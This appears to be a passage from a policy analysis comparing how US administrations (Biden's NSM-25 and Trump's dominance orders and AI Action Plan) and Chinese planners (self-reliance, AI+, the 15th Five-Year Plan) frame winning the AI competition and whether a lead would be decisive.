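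If the administration had a more pessimistic estimate of what a Chinese lead would mean, it was most likely in the classified annex, which the official on the press call said "primarily addresses adversary threats".

### Sullivan's speech at the War College

Sullivan presented the memorandum to officers and officials at the National Defense University in Washington on the day Biden signed it. His speech described the same policy as the memorandum but used stronger language in places.

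| Subject | NSM-25 | Launch speech |
|---|---|---|
| The rival | "Strategic competitors", without a name | The People's Republic of China (PRC), several times |
| The danger | "Losing ground" | "Squandering our hard-earned lead" |
| Where AI is going | Impossible to predict with certainty | Anything from exponential growth to a plateau |
| The goal | Preeminence and effective global norms | "We will win the competition for the 21st century" |

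In the last lines of the speech, Sullivan urged the audience to keep rethinking American policy on AI and promised to win the competition for the 21st century. The promise sounds like a belief in a final victory, but that competition is wider than AI, and Sullivan did not claim that a lead in AI would win it.

Sullivan explained the memorandum's uncertainty more fully than the drafters had. Some experts had told him that AI would keep building on itself and might transform the world within the decade. Others thought that progress had slowed or soon would, and that the gradual work of applying existing AI would matter most. Sullivan did not choose between these views, and said that he had to make sure the government was ready "for every scenario along the spectrum".

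In the most worrying passage of the speech, Sullivan warned that AI could cause advantages built up over decades, such as those in space and undersea operations, to "be reduced or eroded entirely". This is a stronger claim than any in NSM-25, because it means a country that fell behind in AI could not count on its submarines to compensate. However, he said only that this "could" happen, and he did not mention nuclear weapons or industry.

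The speech also makes the lead in AI models look less valuable by itself. Sullivan compared a country slow to use its AI with a strong team that loses because it never takes the field. If China adopted AI faster, it could gain the advantage even with worse models.

Sullivan also wanted to keep talking to Beijing. He mentioned a meeting of American and Chinese AI experts in Geneva that May and a United Nations resolution on AI that China had co-sponsored. Such talks fit more easily with a long rivalry that both countries have to live through, though an official who expected AI to bring one side total victory might still want them, to avoid an accident or an attack along the way.

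### What the controls reveal

The administration's actions may have revealed more about its aims than its documents did. The chip controls cost American companies sales in one of their largest markets and angered some allies. Officials still tightened them repeatedly, and eventually rationed chips even to countries that were not adversaries. A government might accept these consequences if it believed that whoever led in AI would win for good. Katzke and Futerman's argument implies that such a government would also have a reason not to state that belief publicly.

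*The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, provides some support for this suspicion. The written justification for the 2022 controls focused on the Chinese military, especially weapons of mass destruction, which some allies thought was an incomplete reason for reversing 25 years of trade policy. CSIS concluded from NSM-25 that the controls had a larger and "mostly unstated" reason, the strategic importance of frontier AI. In the launch speech, Sullivan did describe the controls as limiting access to the chips needed to train and use frontier AI systems "with national security implications".

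Sullivan was probably already thinking about frontier AI in October 2022, although most of the world noticed it only when ChatGPT came out the following month. In *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he recalled that AI demonstrations had impressed him early in his time in office.

Officials also spoke more bluntly in private. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that in background conversations Biden's senior officials always came back to keeping China from getting there first: "Nothing else matters, they basically said." This is a paraphrase, and in context "else" refers to other worries about AI, such as ethics, misinformation and lost jobs. The officials were ranking China above those worries, not necessarily ranking AI above nuclear weapons or the economy. The column also predicts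 that the race will not have one winner, because other countries will soon match any breakthrough through research or theft.

The opposing view is that the controls were aimed at specific military uses, as the government said at the time. In the 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security named nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, electronic warfare, faster military decisions and mass surveillance. It also mentioned that China intended to become "the world leader in AI by 2030", but as background to its account of these uses. When the diffusion rule came out, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told reporters that AI could help adversaries "run nuclear simulations, develop bio weapons and advance their military", according to Defense One.

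The ban was aimed at missiles, but it also applied to civilian buyers such as Chinese shopping websites. The Bureau's reason was that, because of China's policy of military-civil integration (the Bureau calls it "military-civil fusion"), an American seller often cannot tell where a chip will end up. If the government cannot separate military customers from civilian ones, even a narrow aim requires a broad ban. This is a good reason for controlling the chips, but it does not explain why the lead should be as large as possible, since a limit a few generations behind the frontier would also have kept the best chips out of Chinese missiles.

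The gaps in the controls are harder to reconcile with a belief that a lead in AI would be decisive. According to the White House, the diffusion rule still let countries of concern have access to advanced chips for general purposes "from telecommunications to banking". The rule also did not stop American companies from publishing model weights that anyone could download, including the Chinese army. A government that expected the best model to decide the contest would have wanted at least the power to forbid such publication.

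The best explanation of the controls is probably the one Sullivan gave at the War College, that the government had to prepare for every scenario. It might have thought a decisive lead unlikely and still have gone to great lengths to keep China from getting one. This fits Sullivan's later comments to The Cognitive Revolution, where he called the arrival of transformative AI within a few years a "planning assumption" that he had taken very seriously in office but did not regard as inevitable. He also admitted that he had a hard time with ideas such as "recursive self improvement", in which AI systems repeatedly make themselves better. The argument that a decisive lead is possible usually depends on that idea.

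By then Sullivan was a professor at Harvard and no longer spoke for the government, but he was describing his approach in office, which was to "compete like hell" while keeping the competition from becoming a war. In the same interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he said he thought this arrangement could survive even "the advent of very powerful artificial intelligence". If so, the rivalry would continue after the technology arrived, whoever had built it first. He still did not say at what point the competition would be won. In a later essay in *Foreign Affairs*, he wrote that Washington needed "a clear definition of success" in its competition with China.

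## Self-reliance: Chinese AI policy after the export controls

The American controls of October 2022 cut Chinese companies off from the best AI chips. Afterwards, Xi and China's planners gave a higher place to 自立自强 (self-reliance), the aim of not depending on other countries, and described it in more detail. They had already been asking for control of core AI technology for four years, and they went on asking for a leading position in AI after the controls.

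A country can be self-reliant in a technology without leading the field, or lead the field while depending on foreign suppliers. A Chinese company that uses only Chinese tools to make a chip two generations behind Nvidia's is self-reliant but does not lead the field. A company with the world's best face recognition does lead its field, but if its software runs on American chips, it can suddenly lose its supplier. Several of China's best-known AI companies were in roughly that position in 2018.

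### Core technology "in our own hands"

The Politburo held its first study session on AI on October 31, 2018. Gao Wen, a Peking University computer scientist who also sat on the committee advising on the 2017 Plan, gave the lecture. In Xinhua's report, which DigiChina translated as *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018), Xi called for leadership and independence together. He wanted China in "the front ranks" of AI theory and on "the high ground in critical and core technologies", with those technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". The newsletter writer Bishop (2018) noted both aims the same day in *Politburo signals more support for economy*.

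Xi also said that AI had a "lead goose" effect, meaning that progress in AI would pull other technologies and industries along. He called it a "strategic handhold" for gaining the initiative in global competition over science and technology, and he thought it was already affecting "the structure of international politics and economics". Xi came close to saying that AI underlies most other advantages, but he did not describe anything that would end the competition.

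The language of self-reliance therefore predates the 2022 controls, but not American pressure. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from selling parts to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. ZTE had to stop most of its business until the department lifted the ban in July. That September Xi told an audience in the northeastern province of Heilongjiang that protectionism was forcing China onto the road of self-reliance, and that this was not a bad thing. He used 自力更生, an older term from Mao's time.

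By March 2021, when China's legislature approved the 14th Five-Year Plan, Washington had also stopped the telecommunications company Huawei from buying chips made with American technology. Under the plan, self-reliance in science and technology is to serve as "strategic support for national development" (CSET translation). AI is first on the plan's list of frontier technologies, and the planners wanted breakthroughs in basic theory, "dedicated chips", and open-source platforms such as deep learning frameworks, the software libraries that programmers use to build models. The two most popular frameworks at the time, TensorFlow and PyTorch, came from Google and Facebook.

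In the same list, the planners also asked for Chinese chip design tools, key manufacturing equipment and high-purity materials. American officials restricted design tools and equipment the following year, so the planners had correctly identified where China was vulnerable.

These passages give priority to catching up. The planners hoped China would join "the first rank of innovation-oriented countries" by 2035, but they set no target for its rank in AI. The Council on Foreign Relations described the draft as a bet on basic research, with research spending to rise by 7 percent a year.

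### The April 2025 study session

Xi addressed AI again at the Politburo session of April 25, 2025, two and a half years after the export controls began and three months after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the industry with a cheap and capable model. Xinhua's headline, in CSET's translation, lists the priorities in order. China should first "persist in being self-reliant", then be "strongly oriented toward applications", and then develop AI in an orderly way.

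In 2018 Xi said he wanted China to control core technologies, but he didn't specify which ones. Now he named high-end chips and foundational software, such as the operating systems and programming tools that other software depends on. He wanted the chips and software to work together as one "autonomously controllable" system, and he listed policies to support it, including taxes, government purchasing and intellectual property. According to Xinhua's Chinese report, he also admitted that China still had weak points in basic theory and core technology. That sentence is missing from CSET's English version.

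The 2018 phrase "high ground" does not appear in the 2025 report, but the same ambition is there. Xi told officials what they had to do to "win superiority" in AI. The state-run *China Daily* put this more mildly in English, as "secure competitive edge", in the headlines to *Xi urges sound AI advancement* (Cao, 2025).

Specialists who commented on the session for DigiChina disagreed about how much had changed. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how closely the report followed older messages, and it did not mention large language models or AGI. Even the invited lecturer, Zheng Nanning, came from an older branch of AI that deals with computer vision. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded from the emphasis on applications that China believes it can win its competition with the United States by adopting AI widely.

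Xi asked officials for chips and factory applications of AI. He did not call for a race to build the most powerful model, though this was the occasion to do so if he had wanted one. The Politburo may still have discussed DeepSeek at length in private.

### AI+ and the factories

Four months later the State Council put applications ahead of everything else. In the general requirements of its August 2025 opinions on AI+, translated in CSET's *Opinions of the State Council* (2025), it gave the policy's purpose as raising productivity and spreading AI through six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government and global cooperation. It set targets for how widely people should be using AI by 2027 and 2030, and wanted China to enter a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society" by 2035.

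The State Council document's general requirements do not mention a rival or a race. Their only reference to self-reliance is the phrase "security and controllability", which appears in the same sentence as "openness and sharing". The closest they come to claiming rank is the goal for 2027, which CSET translates as "take the lead in achieving" the integration of AI with six fields. The Chinese word, 率先, means doing something before others do, and the State Council did not specify which others. It may have meant only that AI should be integrated with these six fields before the rest of the economy.

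Ministries returned to the language of leadership when they worked out the details. The industry ministry and seven other agencies drew up the *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* on December 25, 2025, and posted them on January 7 (CSET, 2026). The agencies promised a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem and "Chinese solutions" for the development of AI. They also planned to select 1,000 companies as models for others to copy.

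### What the 15th Five-Year Plan added

When the Party published its proposals for the 15th plan in October 2025, Sylvia Ma of the *South China Morning Post* reported that they made technological self-reliance a major goal for the first time in at least a decade. The 2021 plan had also praised self-reliance, but as a support for development. Geopolitechs' *A Quick Reading of the CCP Four Plenary Session Communiqués* notes that the wording changed after five years. The Party now wanted to "accelerate" self-reliance at a high level, which makes it a goal in its own right.

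The political scientist Pei (2025), in *Same Strategy, But Different Emphasis*, finds the new proposals "substantively similar" to the previous ones. In his view, the Party chose a security-centered strategy in October 2020 and is sticking to it, but now takes a gloomier view of the outside world and is putting more money into China's weak points.

The finished outline mostly supports him. Its section on core technology is headed 打好关键核心技术攻坚战, roughly "fight the tough battles for key and core technologies well", a phrase the 2021 plan also used. But the new outline calls for 超常规措施, "extraordinary measures", and for 决定性突破, "decisive breakthroughs", in six fields: integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing (Hubei Daily, 2026, in Chinese).

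This is the closest the Chinese plan comes to the American talk of a decisive advantage, but the goal is different. A decisive breakthrough in machine tools would end China's need to buy them from Germany and Japan without defeating either country. The drafters also used "decisive" to describe the market's role in allocating resources and the importance of Xi's leadership, but in the parts on science and AI they never applied it to a lead in AI.

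In DigiChina's forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. Paul Triolo, writing in the same forum, called AI the "organizing logic" of the industrial program, where it had once been one priority sector among many. The export controls probably had little to do with AI's greater prominence, since the 2021 plan came out before ChatGPT and governments in general have written more about AI since then.

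The effect of the controls is easier to see in the passages on computing. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China read them as a plan to get more computing out of the chips China already has, which it would have less reason to do if it could buy all the chips it wanted. The planners want to link data centers in a national network that sends jobs to idle machines, stop local officials from building data centers nobody needs, and move companies onto shared cloud services. By one state-backed measure, China uses about 28 percent of its cloud capacity or potential, against roughly 60 percent in the United States.

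Schaefer attributes the gap to state companies and government agencies that run their own small data centers instead of renting from the large cloud providers. Charles Sun of Yale, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, described the financial incentives behind the wording. The finance ministry has proposed treating domestic products as 20 percent cheaper than they are when agencies compare bids, and some data centers that use Chinese AI chips reportedly pay half as much for power.

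Observers disagreed about the plan's tone. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary, calls it "remarkably subdued" on AI, even though Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 highest-scoring language models that month. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that many researchers noticed an air of confidence, whereas five years earlier Chinese science officials still worried about falling too far behind the United States. Both could be right, since the confidence was about science and technology in general.

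The 15th Five-Year Plan still uses the language of leadership. Its part on self-reliance opens with a call to seize the high ground of technological development, which EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, renders as "a dominant position". The plan also seeks the high ground in industrial uses of AI. But its parts on science and AI set no date for leading the world in AI and do not repeat the 2017 Plan's goal for 2030, although nobody has withdrawn that goal.

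| Text | What comes first | Self-reliance | Leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study session, October 2018 | Leading in theory and core technology | Core technology "in our own hands" | "Front ranks", "high ground" |
| 14th Five-Year Plan, March 2021 | Catching up in core technology | "Strategic support" for development | First rank of innovative countries by 2035 |
| Study session, April 2025 | Catching up in chips and basic software | In the headline | "Win superiority" |
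| AI+ opinions, August 2025 | Spreading AI through the economy | "Security and controllability" | Barely present |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, October 2025 and March 2026 | Catching up in chips and basic software, then spreading AI | In the title of the part on science | High ground in technology and in industrial uses of AI |

A plan for the whole economy will naturally spend more words on machine tools than a speech about AI, so the fairest comparisons are between the two study sessions and between the two five-year plans. The first session put leading ahead of self-reliance, and the second reversed that order. Both plans put catching up first, and the later one presented it as more urgent. The order had therefore probably changed by March 2021, and the 2022 controls reinforced the change.

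Later texts from 2026 take the same approach. In the government's work report that March, officials said Chinese models had "spearheaded" the global open-source ecosystem and promised to continue AI+. In July, the Chongqing Municipal Government centered its own AI plan on applications and set a target of 250 billion yuan for the city's core AI industry by 2030.

### AI as a public good

Chinese officials rarely answer American statements about AI directly. They complain about hegemony, monopoly and exclusion without saying whom they mean. In the 2026 outline, planners warned that "hegemony and power politics pose greater threats". This warning is hardly a reply to any particular American document, because Chinese diplomats have been denouncing hegemony since the 1970s, when they often meant the Soviet Union.

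Asked about American restrictions on technology in March 2025, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told reporters that blockades had led to breakthroughs and suppression to innovation. This is the self-reliance argument, and it implies that China can overcome the American lead.

The complaint about monopoly goes back at least to October 18, 2023, when Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at a summit in Beijing. The Commerce Department had tightened its chip rules the day before, though Chinese officials must have drafted the initiative earlier. They used it to object to technological monopolies, exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, and coercive measures that disrupt supply chains.

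On July 26, 2025, three days after the White House published its Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become a game for only a few countries and companies, and he proposed a world AI cooperation organization, likely to be based in Shanghai. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the Chinese government published the same day, describes AI as a potential international public good, something that one country can use without leaving less for others. The Chinese plan calls for shared infrastructure, open-source communities, help for developing countries, and a leading role for the United Nations. It also calls for each country to keep its sovereignty over AI, which in China's case includes the right to censor it.

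Xi promoted the proposed organization again at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea that autumn. The planners then put it in the 2026 outline, along with an AI cooperation platform for countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program for building infrastructure abroad. They listed both under AI+, so the same policy officially covers the public good and smart factories.

### Generosity or another route to the top

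There are decent reasons to take this language at face value. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, in the 2025 DigiChina forum, traced the phrase "global public good" to statements by international groups of scientists worried about AI safety, and thought Xi's use of it showed real engagement with them. At the session where he used the phrase, Xi also called the risks of AI "unprecedented", which Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI said no Chinese leader had done before. Chinese companies have also given away a great deal. For example, DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under a license that lets anyone use, change or sell it.

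The other view is that China wants to lead by making other countries depend on it. Xi told officials in April 2025 to "firmly grasp the initiative in AI development and governance", and hosting the organization, writing the standards and supplying the free models would give China considerable initiative. The ministries' phrase "Chinese solutions" also fits this view. Toner expected Beijing to press the theme because the United States was giving up its international role. Open models can also make commercial sense for a country short of chips. As Sun argued in the 2026 DigiChina forum, a company that cannot outspend its rivals on computing may do well to give its model away and compete on efficiency.

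The evidence fits a mixture of the two. China would gain from a rule against shutting countries out, because it is the main country being shut out, but poorer states would gain too. The Biden administration also wanted other countries to depend on American technology, but its diffusion rule restricted exports of the best closed models, whereas Beijing has so far encouraged companies to publish their models' weights. Chorzempa points out that nothing in the new plan would stop a Chinese company such as Alibaba from closing its models later.

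If China became the main supplier of free models, it would have influence over standards and a large group of friendly users, but its rivals would have the models too. Supplying free models therefore makes more sense as a way to pursue a large share of the market than as a way to pursue a decisive lead.

### How much the 2025–2026 texts claim for a lead

In the 2026 outline, China's planners hope AI will "empower all sectors of the economy and society" and bring "revolutionary advances in productivity". The defense publisher Janes reports that the plan also prioritizes the army's shift to "intelligentised" warfare, with more use of AI and unmanned systems. The planners thus treat a lead in AI as far-reaching, slightly more so than in 2017, when the State Council had a separate plan for AI and had not yet tried to fit it into every part of the economy.

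None of these texts describes an end to the race. In October 2025 the Central Committee called modernization "a step-by-step historical process of continuous development and progress", in CSET's translation, and the AI+ targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035 are steps of that kind. China is supposed to enter a new stage of development in 2035, and more stages will presumably follow. Officials did not expect anyone to win the game between great powers, though they wrote that it was becoming "more complex and intense" and referred to "fierce international competition".

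It is harder to judge whether Chinese officials think a lead would last. The policy of self-reliance assumes that China can close the gap in chips, so they do not treat the American lead there as permanent. But Li and Xi complained about monopolies, evidently fearing that the leading countries could keep others behind for a long time. The danger they described came from two kinds of political decision, export bans and exclusive clubs, and a country that makes its own chips is partly protected from an export ban. They did not mention AI that improves itself faster than a rival can follow.

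In the 2026 outline, the planners also listed China's "enormous market, its complete industrial system, and its abundant human resources" as strengths, and told officials to meet an uncertain world with "the certainty of high-quality development". AI is one of several strategic frontier technologies, alongside quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy. The planners never claimed that manufacturing could make up for weakness in AI, and in April 2025 Xi cited the industrial system and the market as reasons China should do well in AI. Whether other strengths could substitute for AI remains an open question, as it was in 2017.

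If the race has no end, neither side can gain a decisive lead as these texts describe it. Triolo thinks Chinese leaders are more worried in private. He wrote after the April 2025 session that they probably saw falling behind in AI as an "existential threat", and increasingly sensed that the United States wanted AGI to gain a decisive strategic advantage over China and use it. If he is right, they take the possibility of a decisive American lead seriously without promising their own officials a Chinese one. Self-reliance would be a sensible first priority for such a government, since a country with its own chips and software can keep working on AI whatever exports Washington allows.

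## Dominance: the January 2025 order and the AI Action Plan

On January 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Section 1 refers to maintaining American "leadership", but section 2, which sets the policy, commits the United States to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The purposes it gives are national security, a competitive economy and human flourishing (Federal Register, 2025).

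Trump's 2019 order and Biden's 2024 memorandum both had "leadership" in their titles. "Dominance" is stronger in ordinary English, since a runner one step ahead leads the race but does not dominate it. In the January 2025 order, Trump defined AI in section 3 by pointing to a statute but did not define dominance, so it is unclear how far ahead the United States has to be.

The January 2025 order uses the verb "sustain", and a country can only sustain something it has, so Trump evidently believed that the United States was already dominant. But dominance in this sense did not end the rivalry with China, and it could be lost. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, later told the Senate that the United States had held a comfortable lead in 2020 but that by 2024 the gap "had begun to close significantly" (Kratsios (2025), in *AI’ve Got a Plan*).

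The rest of the order is administrative. Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's revoked order on AI and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda, and Trump gave three advisers 180 days to write an action plan to achieve the new policy.

### Oil, ships and drones

Trump also used the word "dominance" outside AI policy. In February 2025 he created a National Energy Dominance Council. In April he signed an order called "Restoring America's Maritime Dominance", in which he noted that the United States built less than 1 percent of the world's commercial ships and China about half. "Unleashing American Drone Dominance" followed in June, and the Pentagon later applied the word to military AI.

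In these orders "dominance" seems to mean a very strong position in an industry, with less dependence on foreigners. Nobody in the administration argued, for example, that more American shipyards would end the rivalry with China. The AI order may well use the word in the same way. The word was mostly house style, though a reader who knew only the AI order could easily mistake it for a considered theory of power.

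Trump's use of similar language about ships doesn't show that he thought AI was no more important. In a letter of March 26, 2025, he asked Michael Kratsios how the country could become the "unrivaled world leader" in critical technologies and keep its "technological supremacy" (Trump (2025), in *Letter to Michael Kratsios*). But even there, he named AI alongside quantum information science and nuclear technology in the same sentence.

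### How the White House wrote the Plan

Dean Ball, then an adviser in Kratsios's office, was the main drafter of the Action Plan. After leaving the government, he described the work in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. The office asked for public comments and received a little over 10,000, including some from dairy farmers. By late April the draft was about three-quarters finished, and Ball spent the next two and a half months negotiating with agencies.

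Normally every agency with a stake in a White House document comments on all of it. Ball instead sent each agency only the recommendations that concerned it, with the paragraph introducing them, partly to prevent leaks. He also used AI to simulate the objections he was likely to hear. Offices inside the White House had the full draft about a month before publication, but agencies saw it at the last minute. Ball asked them to approve only their own parts.

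The Pentagon and the Commerce Department approved their own tasks, but nobody asked them to approve the introduction, which contains most of the dominance language. The introduction is good evidence of what the White House wanted to say but weaker evidence of what the rest of the government believed.

Ball told Statecraft that the president's objective for the Plan was simple: "Achieve American AI dominance." He added, "That's it. Period." He was illustrating his view that Republicans like big, plain goals, while Democrats have to satisfy many interest groups. He treated dominance as an instruction from the president and did not say what would happen to China once the United States achieved it.

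### The opening pages

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) begins with a quotation from Trump, who calls it a national security imperative to achieve and maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". This is the strongest wording in the document, because if nobody challenged the United States, the race would in effect be over.

In the original passage, however, Trump was also talking about quantum computing and advanced biotechnology. It comes from another order of January 23, 2025, which set up his council of science advisers. The Plan replaced those two technologies with an ellipsis but kept the plural in "breakthroughs in these fields". Months before the Plan, a prepared statement to the Senate Commerce Committee had quoted the same words in a passage about AI, quantum and nuclear technology.

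Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser, signed the introduction. They begin by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. A few lines later, they describe Trump's order as a call to "retain" dominance. The second statement implies that the country is already dominant, which contradicts the first unless the signatories meant a race for greater dominance.

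According to the AI Action Plan, the country with "the largest AI ecosystem" will decide the world's standards for AI and gain "broad economic and military benefits". An ecosystem here presumably includes the chips, data centers, models and applications, along with the companies that build on them. The criterion is the ecosystem's size rather than having the most capable model. If most of the world's programmers write software for American chips and models, their customers will need those chips and models too, and manufacturers elsewhere will have to make their products compatible.

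The signatories do not explain how a large ecosystem would bring military benefits, or how big they would be. "Broad" benefits could be very valuable without being enough to defeat anyone. By mid-2026 the government was instead promising "economic and security benefits" on its *AI Action Plan* website, which officials later rewrote for "super intelligence".

The signatories then compare the contest with the space race, which the United States won, and say it is imperative that "the United States and its allies" win this one. They name no event that would let Americans say they had won, as the Moon landing did. The Commission had rejected a similar comparison in 2021.

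The AI Action Plan is more specific about the rewards of winning. It predicts a "golden age" with new drugs, new materials and new forms of education, in which scholars will read ancient scrolls that nobody could read before. Most of these gains do not require anyone else to lose. An American patient would benefit just as much from a new drug if China had better AI, provided that the drug reached American hospitals.

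### The recommendations

The policy actions that agencies are supposed to carry out follow the introduction. Ball put the number at more than 90. There are 103 bullet points, although one, on testing AI for national security risks, appears twice word for word.

| Pillar | Actions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 58 | Repeal rules that slow AI down; help displaced workers retrain; study how AI models work; sequence the genomes of life on federal lands |
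| Infrastructure | 29 | Speed up permits for data centers; strengthen the power grid; train electricians and air-conditioning technicians |
| International diplomacy and security | 16 | Sell packages of American AI abroad; explore ways to locate exported chips; control more chipmaking parts; screen orders for synthetic DNA |

None of the 103 uses the word "dominance". Outside its opening pages, the AI Action Plan applies the word to AI only twice, both times in passages introducing the infrastructure pillar. The first says that America's path to AI dominance depends on building more power plants, because American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has expanded its grid rapidly. The second warns that foreign technology in American data centers could undermine US AI dominance.

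The AI Action Plan's recommendations aim to spread the use of AI. The plan identifies "limited and slow adoption" as a bottleneck, especially in large organizations such as hospitals, and calls for a "try-first" culture across industry. The official web summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, says: "Ultimately, it is the uses of technology that create economic growth". Xi and the State Council had been giving Chinese officials much the same advice.

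A small part of the AI Action Plan's recommendations concerns power between states. The plan calls for the armed forces to adopt AI "aggressively" to preserve American military preeminence, for intelligence agencies to monitor foreign frontier AI projects, and for adversaries to be denied advanced computing. None of these recommendations describes using AI to end the competition.

### Putting the four questions to the Plan

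According to the Action Plan, a lead in AI would have far-reaching effects. Its signatories expect AI to change industry, science, the armed forces and even art, and Trump says in the epigraph that breakthroughs could "reshape the global balance of power".

It is harder to say whether the race has an end. The signatories write of winning and offer a "roadmap to victory", which implies a finish, but the prizes they describe have to be won repeatedly. Mobile networks, for example, get a new generation of technical standards roughly every ten years, and a company that shaped the last set has to compete to shape the next. Market share also changes from year to year, so if American companies supplied most of the world's AI in 2030, Chinese companies could start winning back customers in 2031.

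The AI Action Plan gives only weak assurance that an American lead will last. It calls the opportunity "ours to seize, or to lose". Its section on testing frontier models says that because America currently leads, the risks in American models are probably "a preview" of what foreign adversaries will possess "in the near future". This implies that adversaries are likely to reach today's American level fairly soon.

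Both documents treat dominance as something the United States already has and must maintain. Trump ordered officials to sustain it, and the Plan's signatories write of retaining it. This wording is hard to reconcile with the view that today's lead is fragile but the dominance Trump wants would be permanent. The drafters come closest to permanence when they propose turning the current American advantage into "an enduring global alliance", but "enduring" there describes the alliance, which allies can leave.

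The Action Plan does not consider whether other strengths could offset a lead in AI. It mentions China's electricity supply, but as something that helps China compete in AI. It mentions nuclear weapons mainly because AI might help somebody build one. Its position on permanence still shows that it does not treat an AI lead as decisive.

### The case for a claim of decisive advantage

A defender of the stronger reading would first cite what officials said around the Plan. At the launch, Sacks said the United States "must win the AI race" to remain "the leading economic and military power", as Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) reports. Rubio called winning "non-negotiable" in a White House (2025) press release. According to the earlier statement to the Senate Commerce Committee, whoever leads in AI, quantum, nuclear and other emerging technologies will shape the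 "future global order".

Sacks's sentence presents winning in AI as necessary for staying on top, but not as sufficient. A country that won could still decline because of its debts or politics. The Commission's 2021 argument had the same form.

Ball has provided better evidence for the stronger reading. In June 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he said he had written the Plan both for Washington officials in 2025 and for the same officials in the near future, when they would be more "AGI pilled" (more convinced that AGI was coming) and would understand the document differently.

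Ball gave the example of the Pentagon's task of arranging priority access to private computing in a national emergency. He said this task, which reads like a procurement item, refers obliquely to the military "commandeering all the data centers in the country" during a crisis and joining them together for a purpose he didn't specify. A government might want that power if it thought one enormous AI project could decide a war.

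So the Plan's mild language may understate the expectations of at least its main drafter, Ball. But his views do not imply a decisive lead. In September 2025 he told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that there was an 80 to 90 percent chance of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within 20 years (Wiblin). He was skeptical, though, of a godlike AI that can instantly do anything, which is roughly what Bostrom's version of a decisive advantage requires. In 2026 he described the Plan's aim as American "primacy", and thought the best way to achieve it was to be "positive sum" and help the world economy grow.

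Sacks was even less inclined to expect a sudden victory. In August 2025 he welcomed the "vigorous competition" in AI because it "helps America win the AI race, and avoids centralized control", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). Someone who expected the first company to reach a certain point to take everything would not think it healthy for several companies to be close together. Sacks also observed that models still could not set their own objectives and needed people to prompt them and check their work.

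### The case for a claim about markets and standards

On the day the White House published the Action Plan, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which tied dominance to exports. He wrote that the United States must lead in frontier AI and must also get American technology, standards and "governance models" adopted worldwide to "secure our continued technological dominance" (Federal Register's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025)).

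Trump gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an export program. Groups of companies would propose complete packages, from chips and data storage to models and applications for schools or farms, and name the countries they hoped to sell to. Selected packages would get priority for federal loans, loan guarantees and political risk insurance. The government has long used these tools to promote exports such as aircraft.

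Kratsios traced the idea to the first Trump administration, when he asked ministers around the world to remove Huawei equipment. Many refused because the United States had no convenient package to offer, even though he thought the Western alternatives were better. He told this story in CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), where he also said the country needed "the most dominant technological stack in the world". He worried that foreign governments would come to run their tax and health systems on a rival's AI.

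Officials gave similar definitions of winning. Sacks told an audience that if American technology made up, say, 80 percent of the world's computing for AI in five years, "that's winning" (MeriTalk). Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, said in September 2025 that "the metric is market share", though he admitted it would be hard to measure (Axios, *How the White House defines the AI race with China*, 2025).

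A large market share brings political power as well as money, because a government that runs its hospitals on American models has a reason to avoid quarrels with Washington. But that power is limited. Customers can switch, as some did when they replaced Huawei, and China can keep its own market and army whatever Brazil or Indonesia buys. An 80 percent share would also leave a fifth of the market to rivals.

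The commercial reading explains more of the evidence. It fits the export order, the officials' own definitions of winning and the sentence about the largest ecosystem, while the decisive reading depends mostly on the epigraph, the space race and a hint from Ball. The Biden administration had already wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails", but it never called that dominance.

### "Dominance across many domains"

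In the first sentence of Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, Trump made his broadest claim so far, that American leadership in AI would promote national and economic security and "dominance across many domains" (Federal Register (2025)). In the earlier order, dominance was a position in AI, but here it is also something AI leadership would produce in other domains, which Trump did not list. This comes close to claiming that AI underlies most other advantages.

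He also said the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in a technological revolution still in its "earliest days". This suggests a long contest, though he did not say how anyone would know when it was over.

The rest of the order is about American state governments. Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. The argument was that American companies cannot win if they must follow 50 different sets of rules. That argument only requires the race to be close enough for regulation to affect the outcome, and a large claim about dominance helps to justify overriding the states.

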